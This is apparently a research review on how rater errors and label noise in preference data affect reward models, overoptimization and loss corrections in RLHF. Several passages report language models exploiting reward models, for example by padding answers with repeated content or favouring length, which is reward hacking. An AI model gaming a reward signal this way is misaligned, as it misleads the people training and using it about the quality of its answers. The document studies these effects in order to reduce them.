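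The three sources differ in more than noise, so the follow-up tests are more informative. When Dubois and colleagues removed the flips from the pool of 13 prompts, quality kept rising with larger n. When they added flips to the GPT-4 prompt's labels, overoptimization seemed to appear. They also trained reward models at flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent. The lowest rate at which quality eventually fell was 25 percent, and overoptimization grew fairly steadily with the flip rate. All these tests used best-of-n, which ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so the flips must have changed the order of the answers.

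For the win rates in the last column, people compared each language model's answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. The starting model won 44 percent of the time. PPO on the noisy simulated labels did not improve that rate, while PPO on GPT-4's consistent labels raised it by six points. Each rate has a standard error of nearly two points. The flips may not explain the whole difference, because the pool also contained models weaker than GPT-4.

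The crowd workers were much less consistent than GPT-4, yet their labels produced the best language model. This isn't evidence that inconsistency helps, because other crowd workers judged the answers. The human labels reflected the preferences of people like those judges, while GPT-4's labels were consistent but partly reflected different preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowd workers 65 percent of the time, about as often as a fourth crowd worker did. But a human rater's disagreements with the majority are partly random and can average out, while those of a nearly deterministic rater can't.

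The training details also fit the argument about scale. Dubois and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.02 for the human labels and 0.002 for the simulated ones, and they note that the right value depends on the scale of the scores and on when training stops. The simulated labels, which are noisier and so should produce smaller gaps, got the lighter penalty. Tuning the penalty this way removes whatever protection small gaps provide.

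### Ensembles with and without flips

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion, and most of the reward models 44 million. They trained the reward models on 46,000 comparisons, both with the gold model's labels and with 25 percent of those labels flipped.

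One study used flipped labels to reproduce the classic rise and fall of true reward under best-of-n sampling. Without flips, the researchers found overoptimization difficult to observe, even with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. If flips had made reward models harder to exploit, overoptimization would have been more difficult to observe with flips than without them.

They mainly tested whether combining several reward models helps. They trained five on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest of the five, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five.

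| Best-of-n result | Original labels | 25% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain over a single reward model | about 30% | about 75% |
| Average score | No overoptimization | Overoptimization |
| Lowest score | No overoptimization | No overoptimization |
| Average minus disagreement penalty | No overoptimization | No overoptimization |

An average is vulnerable because one reward model that badly overrates an answer can lift that answer's average score above the rest. With the original labels, such errors were evidently too small or too rare to matter.

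The gains in the table are relative to the scores of single reward models, which probably exaggerates the effect of noise. Another measure is how often the combined models led to a better answer than a single one. With the disagreement penalty, this happened under best-of-n 57.2 percent of the time with the original labels and 58.2 percent with flips. Under PPO, the rates were 60.2 and 63.0 percent. The differences between the original labels and flips are within the variation between individual reward models.

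The PPO results directly test whether noisy reward models need a smaller KL penalty. When the language model optimized the average score, the KL penalty that gave the best final quality was 0.01 with the original labels and 0.1 with flipped ones. The best penalty was ten times larger with flipped labels even though flips shrink the gaps between scores, which by itself should have made it smaller. To eliminate overoptimization against a single reward model trained on flipped labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. With the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality.

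Coste and colleagues include a sample answer that shows exploitation. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, a language model trained against a single reward model named the right one, then repeated in slightly different words that it was a major hub. They think the reward model had learned to favour length regardless of content.

Disagreement among the five reward models helps explain these results. It started much higher with flipped labels than with the original ones. When the language model optimized the average score, disagreement grew about 2.5 times during training, so the language model was moving toward answers that the reward models scored inconsistently. With the penalty for disagreement, it grew by only about 20 percent.

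Lower confidence can protect against exploitation if it is limited to answers on which the reward model has little data. A penalty on those answers changes their rank, so it works even with best-of-n. Flipped labels, however, lower confidence mainly where the reward model learns from many similar pairs, and its ranking is already most reliable there.

Developers cannot tell from validation loss which reward models are vulnerable to overoptimization. Among the reward models that Coste and colleagues trained without flipped labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. They also trained for five passes over the data, so the models trained with flipped labels may have memorized individual flips. A developer who trains for one pass would probably see a smaller effect.

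### How much optimization noisy data can support

Aouad and colleagues trained for one pass and used Bradley–Terry noise, which falls mostly on close pairs. Their theory sets a limit on how much true quality optimization can add. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, then

gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the permitted KL distance from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger K helps only until it reaches roughly log(pM). With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that is 6.9, the KL distance of best-of-n at about n = 2,700. Beyond that point, a developer adds risk for no further gain.

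The same upper limit applies to clean and noisy labels because the proof only counts how many relevant answers appear in the dataset, and flipping labels doesn't change that number. This doesn't show that noise is harmless, since noise may still affect how close a developer can get to the limit. Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-designed dataset can achieve a gain of the same form, √min(log M, K), multiplied by a constant that depends on the noise.

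With M comparisons to make, their design picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair once. Clean labels then give the exact order. With noisy labels, ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win gives an approximate order, and the loss from using it tends to zero as the dataset grows. However, the proof's bound on this loss shrinks extremely slowly. If the noise scale equals s, it takes more than about 10⁷⁰ comparisons for the bound to fall below one standard deviation of reward. The actual loss is surely far smaller, but we can't use the theorem to estimate the loss from noise in a real dataset. Real datasets also rarely compare every pair, so each answer appears in far fewer comparisons and the errors in its labels are less likely to cancel out.

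In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and each answer appeared in only one pair. In the noisy version, noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels. The starting network, the order of the comparisons and the test answers stayed the same, so any difference comes from the noise. For each dataset size, Aouad and colleagues found the peak gold score over all values of n up to 8,192 and checked how closely the peaks followed √log M. They also replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers by their scores. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that the formula explains.

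| Reward model | Optimization | Original labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6 billion parameters | Reweighting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7 billion parameters | Reweighting | 0.989 | 0.953 |

The noisy and noiseless curves have much the same shape, with more comparisons supporting more useful optimization and the returns diminishing at a similar rate. But R² measures only how well the formula fits the points, so it would be just as high if noise lowered every peak by the same amount. And because each point is a peak, the formula doesn't describe how fast quality falls when a developer optimizes past it. The experiment is good evidence that noise of this kind leaves the benefit of more data intact, but the fits are no evidence that it makes a reward model harder to exploit.

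### The search for a case where noise helped

Experiments in which added label noise reduced exploitation are hard to find. The closest result is in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models performed better when trained with moderately accurate reward models than with highly accurate ones. The study used three small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness.

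They varied accuracy by stopping the reward models' training at different points, from two steps to several thousand, and did not change the labels. Undertraining and label noise both tend to keep the gaps between scores small, so the result could still support the regularization argument. But the scores don't follow a consistent pattern. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the one that worked best gave higher and more variable scores for relevance, higher and less variable scores for factuality, and lower and more variable scores for completeness. If small gaps were the cause, the best reward models should have had less variable scores on all three tasks.

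The evaluation is also weak. Chen and colleagues graded the language models with other reward models, which were 70 to 78 percent accurate, hardly better than the best ones used in training. They compared many combinations of reward model and training length, so a moderately accurate model could easily have produced the best result by chance. They also stopped training when the language model moved too far from its starting point, which gave it less opportunity to exploit the reward model.

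Noise tests from 2026 mostly measure accuracy and do not optimize a language model against the noisy reward models. Afsharrad and colleagues, for example, found that accuracy on RewardBench's safety category stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 until every training label was random. They concluded that noise affects some kinds of judgment more than others, but they did not test whether a language model would learn to exploit the weaknesses.

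*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests noise and exploitation separately. The paper's reward model builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors and treats them as uncertain. The paper compares it with ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models built on two versions of Google's Gemma, each with about 2 billion parameters. The table gives the ordinary models' accuracy on held-out pairs.

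| Training comparisons | Labels flipped | Gemma | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0% | 68.8% | 74.5% |
| 40,000 | 25% | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 400,000 | 25% | 69.5% | 74.5% |

Flipping a quarter of the labels lowered accuracy by two to three points, and ten times as much data made up for the loss. On accuracy alone, this supports the view that random noise mostly wastes data. The factor-based model was more accurate than the ordinary one in all of these settings, with or without flipped labels.

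Duan and colleagues tested exploitation using the original labels and best-of-n with up to 405 answers. Of the three reward models tested, the ordinary one gave its selected answers the highest scores, but a gold model rated those answers lowest. High scores alone can't have caused this, because best-of-n picks the top-scoring answer however high its score is. A likelier cause is reliance on length. On pairs where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the ordinary model's scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length, compared with 0.123 for the factor-based model. Flipping labels would probably increase this reliance, since Wu found that reward models relied more on length as the flip rate rose.

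### What small models and artificial flips can show

These experiments used reward models far smaller than those at leading companies. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models overoptimize less, so quality may start to fall at a higher flip rate for large ones. Larger size didn't remove the problem in the range Coste and colleagues tested. With flipped labels and best-of-n, the ensemble with the disagreement penalty beat single reward models 58.2 percent of the time at 44 million parameters and 73.8 percent at 1.3 billion. Larger networks can fit individual flipped labels more easily, which might explain the increase, but Coste and colleagues didn't test this.

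The use of gold models and simulated raters is a further limitation, because a reward model can learn another network's preferences more easily than people's, especially if the two networks were trained similarly. Experiments with clean simulated labels may therefore understate how much exploitation would occur with human labels, even from perfectly careful raters, which would make noise look more important than it is.

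Most of these studies flipped the label on every pair with the same probability. This kind of noise should average out best, but it still made overoptimization worse at a flip rate of 25 percent. Dubois and colleagues saw no decline at 17.5 percent, so moderate random noise may do little visible damage if optimization is also moderate.

Flipping labels at a uniform rate is a poor test of the claim that disagreement records preference strength, because the flips don't depend on that strength. The crowd workers in the study by Dubois and colleagues really did disagree, and overoptimization followed. But there are no error-free labels from the same workers for comparison, so we can't use this result alone to separate the effect of their errors from the effect of having only 10,000 comparisons.

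## How the errors of real raters differ from random label flips

Most experiments on exploitation flipped 25 percent of the labels, with the same probability for every pair. How well these flips represent human rating depends on how often people err and on which pairs.

### From agreement to error rates

Published agreement rates show how often two judgments of the same pair match, not how often either is wrong. It's tempting to read the 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's labelers as a 27 percent error rate, but a mistake by either of two raters is enough to cause a mismatch. Suppose each rater errs independently with probability e, whatever the pair. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

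agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

and therefore

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 73 percent implies that each rater errs about 16 percent of the time.

The error rate implied by an agreement rate also depends on who is being compared. Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed 63 percent of the time. If both groups err equally often, their error rate is 25 percent. If the researchers never err, every mismatch is a crowd worker's mistake, and the crowd workers' error rate is 37 percent. Dubois and colleagues compared one crowd worker with the majority of three others. Because a majority is more reliable than one person, the same agreement rate would imply a higher individual error rate than it would between two individual crowd workers.

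| Comparison | Agreement | Error rate if all raters err equally |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI labelers with one another | 73% | 16% |
| Anthropic researchers with crowd workers | 63% | 25% |
| One crowd worker with the majority of three others | 65% | 27% |

Two raters who each flip a random 25 percent of their labels agree 62.5 percent of the time, so a 25 percent flip rate is about right for the two lower-agreement groups and too high for OpenAI's labelers. Measuring a near tie takes about 2.2 times as many labels at a 16 percent error rate as it would without errors, and 4 times as many at 25 percent. Dubois and colleagues saw no overoptimization at a flip rate of 17.5 percent. Raters who agree 73 percent of the time would have an error rate of about 16 percent if their errors were random, so they might cause none in a similar setup.

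Experiments that flip human labels start from data that already contain errors, while experiments with a gold reward model start from an error rate of zero. If 16 percent of the human labels are already wrong, flipping a random 25 percent of all the labels raises the error rate to 33 percent.

Newer datasets often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. These datasets use a version that gives more weight to large disagreements than small ones, so the formula above cannot convert it into an error rate. Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, in which three to five people scored each answer separately. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.489 for annotators who compared the HelpSteer2 answers directly.

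Their published dataset has a kappa of 0.878, but this reflects how they selected the labels. For each pair they kept the three most similar judgments, then dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three differed widely and the 22 percent whose average rounded to no preference. Selecting similar labels would raise agreement even if the raters had guessed.

### Errors on close pairs

The 16 percent figure assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose raters never err on 46 percent of pairs and toss a coin on the other 54 percent. Two raters would still agree 73 percent of the time, because half of the coin tosses match, but 27 percent of their labels would be wrong. As long as raters err independently and are never wrong more than half the time on any pair, 73 percent agreement implies an average error rate between 16 and 27 percent. If they follow the Bradley–Terry formula and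 the reward gaps have a bell-shaped distribution, the average error rate is just under 20 percent.

The higher error rate is less harmful here. If labels are random only when two responses are equally good, neither label is wrong for those pairs, and the reward model learns the right order from the others.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* simulates raters between these extremes. These raters follow the σ(βΔ) rule described earlier, so a higher β means fewer errors. The table compares their error rates with those of random flips.

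| True gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 38% | 18% | 25% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 0.2% | 25% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | almost 0% | 25% |

The bottom row matters most for exploitation. In the earlier example with one comparison per rare answer, a terrible answer had a 25 percent chance of outranking a good one. A rater with β = 1 would make that mistake only 2 percent of the time if the gap were 4. Simulating rater error as random flips therefore probably overstates how often a terrible answer comes out on top and understates how often a slightly worse one does.

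The paper used gold reward models to label 40,000 pairs. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 lowered the share of wrong labels from 38 to 5 percent. The paper then measured how much best-of-500 improved the gold score. Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, their performance fell more than that of a simpler model, a classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. This is surprising because the simulated errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, apart from the scale β. Evidently, assuming the right kind of error does not guarantee the best reward model when data are limited.

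A second experiment made the pairs closer in quality without changing the rater. For each prompt, the paper's simulation ranked ten answers and compared the two in the middle. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the gold score. Comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in quality, helped a lot, but it helped less when the original pairs were already the best and worst of the ten answers. Randomly chosen pairs had average gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary data collection may have the same problem. Close pairs produce more errors, and even a correct label on a close pair carries little information about the rest of the scale. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

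Evidence from human raters is less direct. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Most of this 5.1-point gap came from slight preferences, which favored the second answer in 18.5 percent of pairs and the first in 14.8 percent. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the answer people read last makes a stronger impression, or that better language models happened to write more of the second answers. The first explanation fits well with the gap being mostly in slight preferences, since a small bias can decide a near tie but seldom reverses a clear preference.

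If small biases affect how raters judge close pairs, their errors on those pairs aren't purely random, because a bias decides between two nearly equal answers the same way each time. Showing the answers in random order easily removes bias from the order of presentation. A preference for longer answers is not easy to remove this way, because an answer's length stays the same wherever it appears.

Close pairs also carry some information. When two answers had received the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time. Reducing the weight of such pairs may work better than deleting them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by the stated preference strength, so that a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5 to 92.7 percent. Using the same ratings to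 require a wider gap in reward scores for stronger preferences left accuracy at 91.5 percent.

### Raters who differ consistently

Raters often hold strong and opposite views of the same pair, which would be rare if most disagreement came from close pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that on 11 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, at least one person significantly preferred the first answer and at least one significantly preferred the second. A broader count, which includes disagreements where only one side felt strongly, came to 39 and 24 percent.

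Taste and unclear prompts are the main causes of these disagreements. For a prompt asking whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer has 356 words and the other 53, and neither is wrong. For another prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer describes the server and the other acts like one. Mistakes in the answers, such as false claims, played a part in 14 percent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Even in those cases, some raters may have noticed a mistake and forgiven it.

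The formula for converting agreement into error doesn't apply when raters' tastes differ, because two people with opposite tastes can both report their preferences perfectly and still never agree.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models learn which pairs people disagree on. They trained 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models on the majority vote and on every individual vote, then measured how confident the models were in their preferred answer on 500 held-out pairs per dataset.

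| Held-out MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority votes | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% |
| Raters agreed on a tie | 66% | 58% |

Training on all the votes made the models less confident both on pairs that divided the raters and on pairs with a clear winner, as the regularization argument predicts. But the models were still about as confident on the divided pairs as on the clear ones. The disagreement lowered their confidence in general without teaching them where people disagree, much as label smoothing would.

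That result weakens the claim that ordinary reward models recover preference strength from real disagreement, at least with a few votes per pair and datasets of this size. The votes may still contain that information, since Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, and these were noticeably better at identifying pairs that divided raters. Developers may need to change what the model predicts as well as keep the votes.

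Lasting differences between raters average out as more raters are added, but not as the same raters label more. Suppose raters' individual biases toward long answers vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the score scale. The average bias of ten raters then has a standard deviation of 0.25, however many labels they produce. With 227 raters, it falls to 0.05. Even then, the labels reflect the average preference of the people hired, which may differ from that of the users.

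Filtering for agreement is a doubtful remedy for rater errors. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared human and simulated labels for training AI agents. Training only on examples with high agreement between annotators did not meaningfully improve the agents' performance. Human and simulated labels could also lead to similar performance without agreeing strongly with each other. These results come from reinforcement learning outside language models, but they suggest that agreement may be a poor measure of how useful labels are.

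### Biases that raters share

Individual differences at least leave a trace in the votes. A bias that everyone shares does not. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, explain why with a small extension of the Bradley–Terry model. Rater k adds a personal bias θₖ to the score of any answer with some attribute, such as being long. When a long answer A meets a short answer B,

P(rater k prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ)

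Suppose a long answer and a short answer are equally good, and two raters have biases of 1.5 and 0.5 points toward the long one. The first rater chooses the long answer 82 percent of the time, and the second chooses it 62 percent of the time. Now suppose instead that the extra length makes the long answer one point better, and the raters' biases are 0.5 and −0.5. They choose the long answer just as often as before. From the votes, we can tell that the first rater's bias is one point higher than the second's, but not whether the average bias is 1 or 0.

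Ferrara and colleagues prove in general that votes determine the differences between raters' biases but not their average, provided the raters' comparisons overlap enough. They also prove that a reward can absorb the shared part of a bias, because that part depends only on the answer, but not the individual deviations, because those depend on the rater's identity, which the model isn't given.

This mathematical argument does not depend on how strong human biases are. The experiments measure what happens when a bias is present. The first simulated 60 raters who favoured answers signed with certain first names. Before training, a small language model signed with woman-coded and man-coded names about equally often. After DPO training on the simulated votes, the probability of a woman-coded name was 0.96.

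The model learned a strong preference even when the raters disagreed. For a second attribute, whether the name was coded as black or white, 20 of the 60 raters leaned the opposite way from the other 40. Their votes partly cancelled out, yet the trained model still gave the names favoured by the majority a probability of 0.99.

Ferrara and colleagues then used real votes from 227 MultiPref raters. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73 percent of the time. DPO lengthened a 0.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (word fragments) and an 8-billion-parameter model's answers from 310 to 378. Adding a bias term for length to the training loss removed about half the increase.

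Only part of this is evidence of error, because longer answers are sometimes better. The theorem shows that votes are not enough to distinguish a bias toward length from a real benefit. Ferrara and colleagues say developers have to choose how much of the preference to keep, and they call this decision normative. Training also does not always amplify a preference. Raters favoured answers with Markdown formatting about as strongly as long ones, but DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown.

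A shared bias also distorts agreement rates. If two raters independently choose the longer of two equally good answers 73 percent of the time, they agree on 61 percent of such pairs instead of 50 percent. The formula in the first part of this section would convert this increase into a higher estimate of accuracy.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a numerical example of their untested hypothesis about stressful working conditions. If stress shifts raters' choices by 15 percentage points toward one style of answer, and a fifth of the labels come from stressed raters, the recorded preference shifts by three points. For an evenly matched pair, that changes the reward gap by 0.12. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the favoured style by 3.3, so a small bias in the labels could become a large one in the language model.

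Shared conditions also reduce the value of a large workforce. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 raters together provide only as much information as 48 independent raters, so even harmless fluctuations in their judgments would average out slowly.

### Testing different errors at the same rate

Researchers can test whether the pattern of errors matters by holding the share of wrong labels constant and changing where the errors fall. Much of this work involves training simulated robots. A simulated teacher compares two short clips of a robot's movement, using a programmed reward hidden from the learner.

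*B-Pref* (2021) provides a widely used set of simulated teachers. One chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and another reverses its choices at a constant rate. A third, short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip. If each earlier moment counts 90 percent as much as the next, the last ten moments of a 50-moment clip carry about 65 percent of the weight. This teacher can make the same error every time it sees a pair, so repeating the question would not expose it. A fourth, which *RIME* (2024) describes, reports a tie when two clips earn nearly the same reward.

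Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained reward models for simulated users, using either exact preferences or preferences with B-Pref noise. With 12 users, noise raised the average satisfaction score on two of four tasks and lowered it on the other two. On one task, noise raised the score from 0.250 to 0.309 with 12 users but lowered it from 0.309 to 0.244 in runs with more users. These mixed results give no reason to add noise on purpose.

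Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared error patterns directly in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. The table shows the average return, a measure of how well the robot performed its task, when 30 percent of the labels were wrong.

| Where the errors fell | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
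| Pairs with the narrowest predicted gaps | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs that differed in joint force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Similar movements and narrow gaps combined | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Random errors were the least harmful on two tasks and the most harmful on the third. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied a lot, so many of the differences may be due to chance. Two differences are too large to dismiss easily: errors on the narrowest gaps did far more damage than random errors on HalfCheetah, and errors linked to joint force did far less damage than random errors on Walker.

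The narrow-gap test produces more errors than human uncertainty would. Li and colleagues reversed the label on every pair whose gap fell below a threshold, so the teacher was always wrong on those pairs, whereas a person who cannot tell two clips apart would be right about half the time. The threshold also depended on the reward model's current predictions, so the mislabeled pairs changed as the model learned and continued to be the ones it was least sure about.

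Part of the difference between error types also comes from the learning algorithm used in these runs, *RIME*, which has a filter built for random flips. The filter looks for labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. Random flips on clear pairs do this, but errors on close pairs do not. On HalfCheetah, RIME failed to give the best result in 94 percent of the settings, even though the three competing methods had no protection against noise.

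Li and colleagues also used language models that can read images as teachers, whose errors nobody had designed. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model was wrong on 45.8 percent of pairs. The learner still reached a return of −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. The model made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar images, so its labels on pairs of clearly different images remained useful. This resembles the coin-toss example above, where a high error rate does little harm.

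The advantage did not hold at lower error rates. With a larger model, which erred on 7 percent of pairs, the learner reached −158, compared with −22 with random errors. The larger models had only one run each, so these figures are weak evidence. In a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, the learner did not succeed with either kind of error.

Human labels can look even worse. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined human comparisons of a robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the programmed reward 60 percent of the time in one dataset and 55 percent in the other. Random flips at those rates would make the labels favour the worse clip on average, and a learner that trusted them should get worse. Yet the paper's method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets, and an older method scored 76.3 and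 75.1.

Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise that limits performance. They point out that all the preference-based methods they tested did worse on another task when they flipped nearly half of the simulated labels. But noise doesn't explain the good scores on the pen task. People may have judged the movements by a different standard from the programmed reward, in which case many of the labels were not errors. Or the labels may have mattered little, because the method also learned from recorded movements and had a component that imitates them. A test with the labels removed or shuffled would help decide between these explanations.

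### Which errors each view describes

The view that rater errors average out holds for independent slips. It also mostly holds for close pairs, as long as raters choose the better answer more than half the time. Errors on close pairs may be frequent, but each one reverses only a small difference in quality. Random flips make this view look worse than it should, because they also reverse obvious choices. The view fails when raters share a bias, or when raters differ from one another and a few of them provide most of the labels.

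The claim that noise reflects preference strength holds only for errors that become more common as two responses get closer in quality. The claim that noise regularizes the model applies more broadly, because any disagreement on similar pairs lowers the model's confidence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, real disagreement had this general effect, but ordinary reward models did not learn from it which pairs were divisive.

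Shared biases are the strongest support for the view that noise damages reward models. If nearly all raters prefer longer answers, that preference is a real pattern in the labels, so a reward model learns it on the first pass, without memorizing individual labels, and applies it to new answers. Optimization can then raise the score just by making answers longer. Random flips add no such pattern, so experiments that use them may overstate the harm from careless raters and miss the harm from careful raters who share a bias.

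## What smoothing, noise correction and noise-robust losses do to the reward gap

A developer who can't clean the labels can still change the loss. The main options are label smoothing, noise correction, and losses whose optimum doesn't change when labels flip at random. Smoothing narrows the reward gap further than the flips already have, while noise correction widens it again, which removes any regularization the flips provided.

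### A cost on wide gaps, added or removed

Write ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) for the standard loss, where Δ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. If the record had named the other answer, the loss would have been ℓ(−Δ). The difference between the two is the gap itself:

ℓ(−Δ) = log(1 + e^Δ) = Δ + log(1 + e^(−Δ)) = ℓ(Δ) + Δ

Label smoothing, which trains toward a target of 1 − ε instead of 1, mixes the two losses:

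(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = ℓ(Δ) + εΔ

Smoothing therefore gives the standard loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. On average, random flips at rate η also add such a penalty, ηΔ, where Δ is now measured in favour of the answer that raters meant to choose.

Backward correction removes that cost. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to turn any loss into one whose average over random flips equals the original loss on clean labels. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes and to deep networks. They start from the transition matrix, the table of probabilities with which each true label becomes each recorded label, and multiply the losses by its inverse. For comparisons with a constant flip rate, this gives

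((1 − η)ℓ(Δ) − ηℓ(−Δ)) / (1 − 2η) = ℓ(Δ) − ηΔ / (1 − 2η)

With Δ again measured in favour of the intended winner, the correction subtracts ηΔ/(1 − 2η) from the loss on the share 1 − η of labels that are right and adds the same amount on the share η that are reversed. On average it subtracts ηΔ, which cancels the ηΔ that the flips added.

At a rate of 25 percent, smoothing adds 0.25Δ to the loss and backward correction subtracts 0.5Δ. Backward correction is therefore smoothing with a strength of −0.5, which sets a target of 1.5 for the recorded winner and −0.5 for the loser.

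Mitchell (2023) proposed a smoothed version of DPO, called conservative DPO. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed a backward-corrected version, called robust DPO, and noted that the same loss can train a reward model. At a 25 percent noise rate, their correction adds 0.5 to every label's push on the reward gap, including the push from reversed labels. They argue that this still helps on average because correct labels outnumber reversed ones.

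If a share q of a pair's labels favours A and the flip rate is η, backward correction fits the reward gap to a corrected share of (q − η)/(1 − 2η). At a flip rate of 25 percent, a single label for A gives a corrected share of 1.5. No probability can reach 1.5, so the corrected loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Collecting several labels does not always solve this. Seven votes out of ten for A give 0.9, which a finite gap can match, but eight give 1.1, and the loss again keeps falling. If 90 percent of people prefer A and a quarter of the labels flip, A gets eight or more votes out of ten 38 percent of the time.

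Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming the scores are bounded. They show that, for a simple class of models and data that cover the relevant answers well, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. This is the multiplier derived earlier for near ties. Robust DPO needs the extra comparisons because its correction removes the bias from flipped labels but can't recover the information lost to them.

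### Adding the flips to the prediction

Forward correction leaves the labels' losses alone and changes the prediction. It applies the earlier formula for constant-rate flips to the model's own probability, σ(Δ), and takes the negative logarithm of the result:

−log((1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ))

In the earlier case, a flip rate of 25 percent turns a 90 percent preference into 70 percent of the records. With forward correction, the reward model fits those records best by predicting 0.9. Patrini and colleagues proved in general that, with unlimited data, forward correction on noisy labels has the same optimum as the original loss on clean ones. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the corrected loss also never falls below −log 0.75, or 0.288.

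Reward modelling adopted this idea early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random. Half of the random answers would be right by chance, so this is forward correction with a flip rate of 5 percent. They reasoned that people keep making some mistakes however large the difference in reward is, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an error rate that approaches zero as the difference grows.

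In July 2026 the same loss appeared under a new name. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, proposed the Unbiased Reward Model, which they train with

−log((e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1)), where a = η/(1 − η)

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − η gives ((1 − η)e^Δ + η)/(e^Δ + 1), which equals (1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ). Their loss therefore differs from forward correction only by the constant log(1 − η), which does not affect training.

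Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down this loss for DPO two years earlier and set it aside as biased. It is biased in the sense that its average over the flips does not equal the clean loss, as the backward-corrected loss's average does. But it can also be called unbiased, because training minimizes the loss and the minimum is at the right gap. They also showed that the smoothed loss is never lower than the forward-corrected one, so smoothing can be treated as an approximation to forward correction. It is a poor approximation for finding the right gap, because it moves the best gap in the opposite direction.

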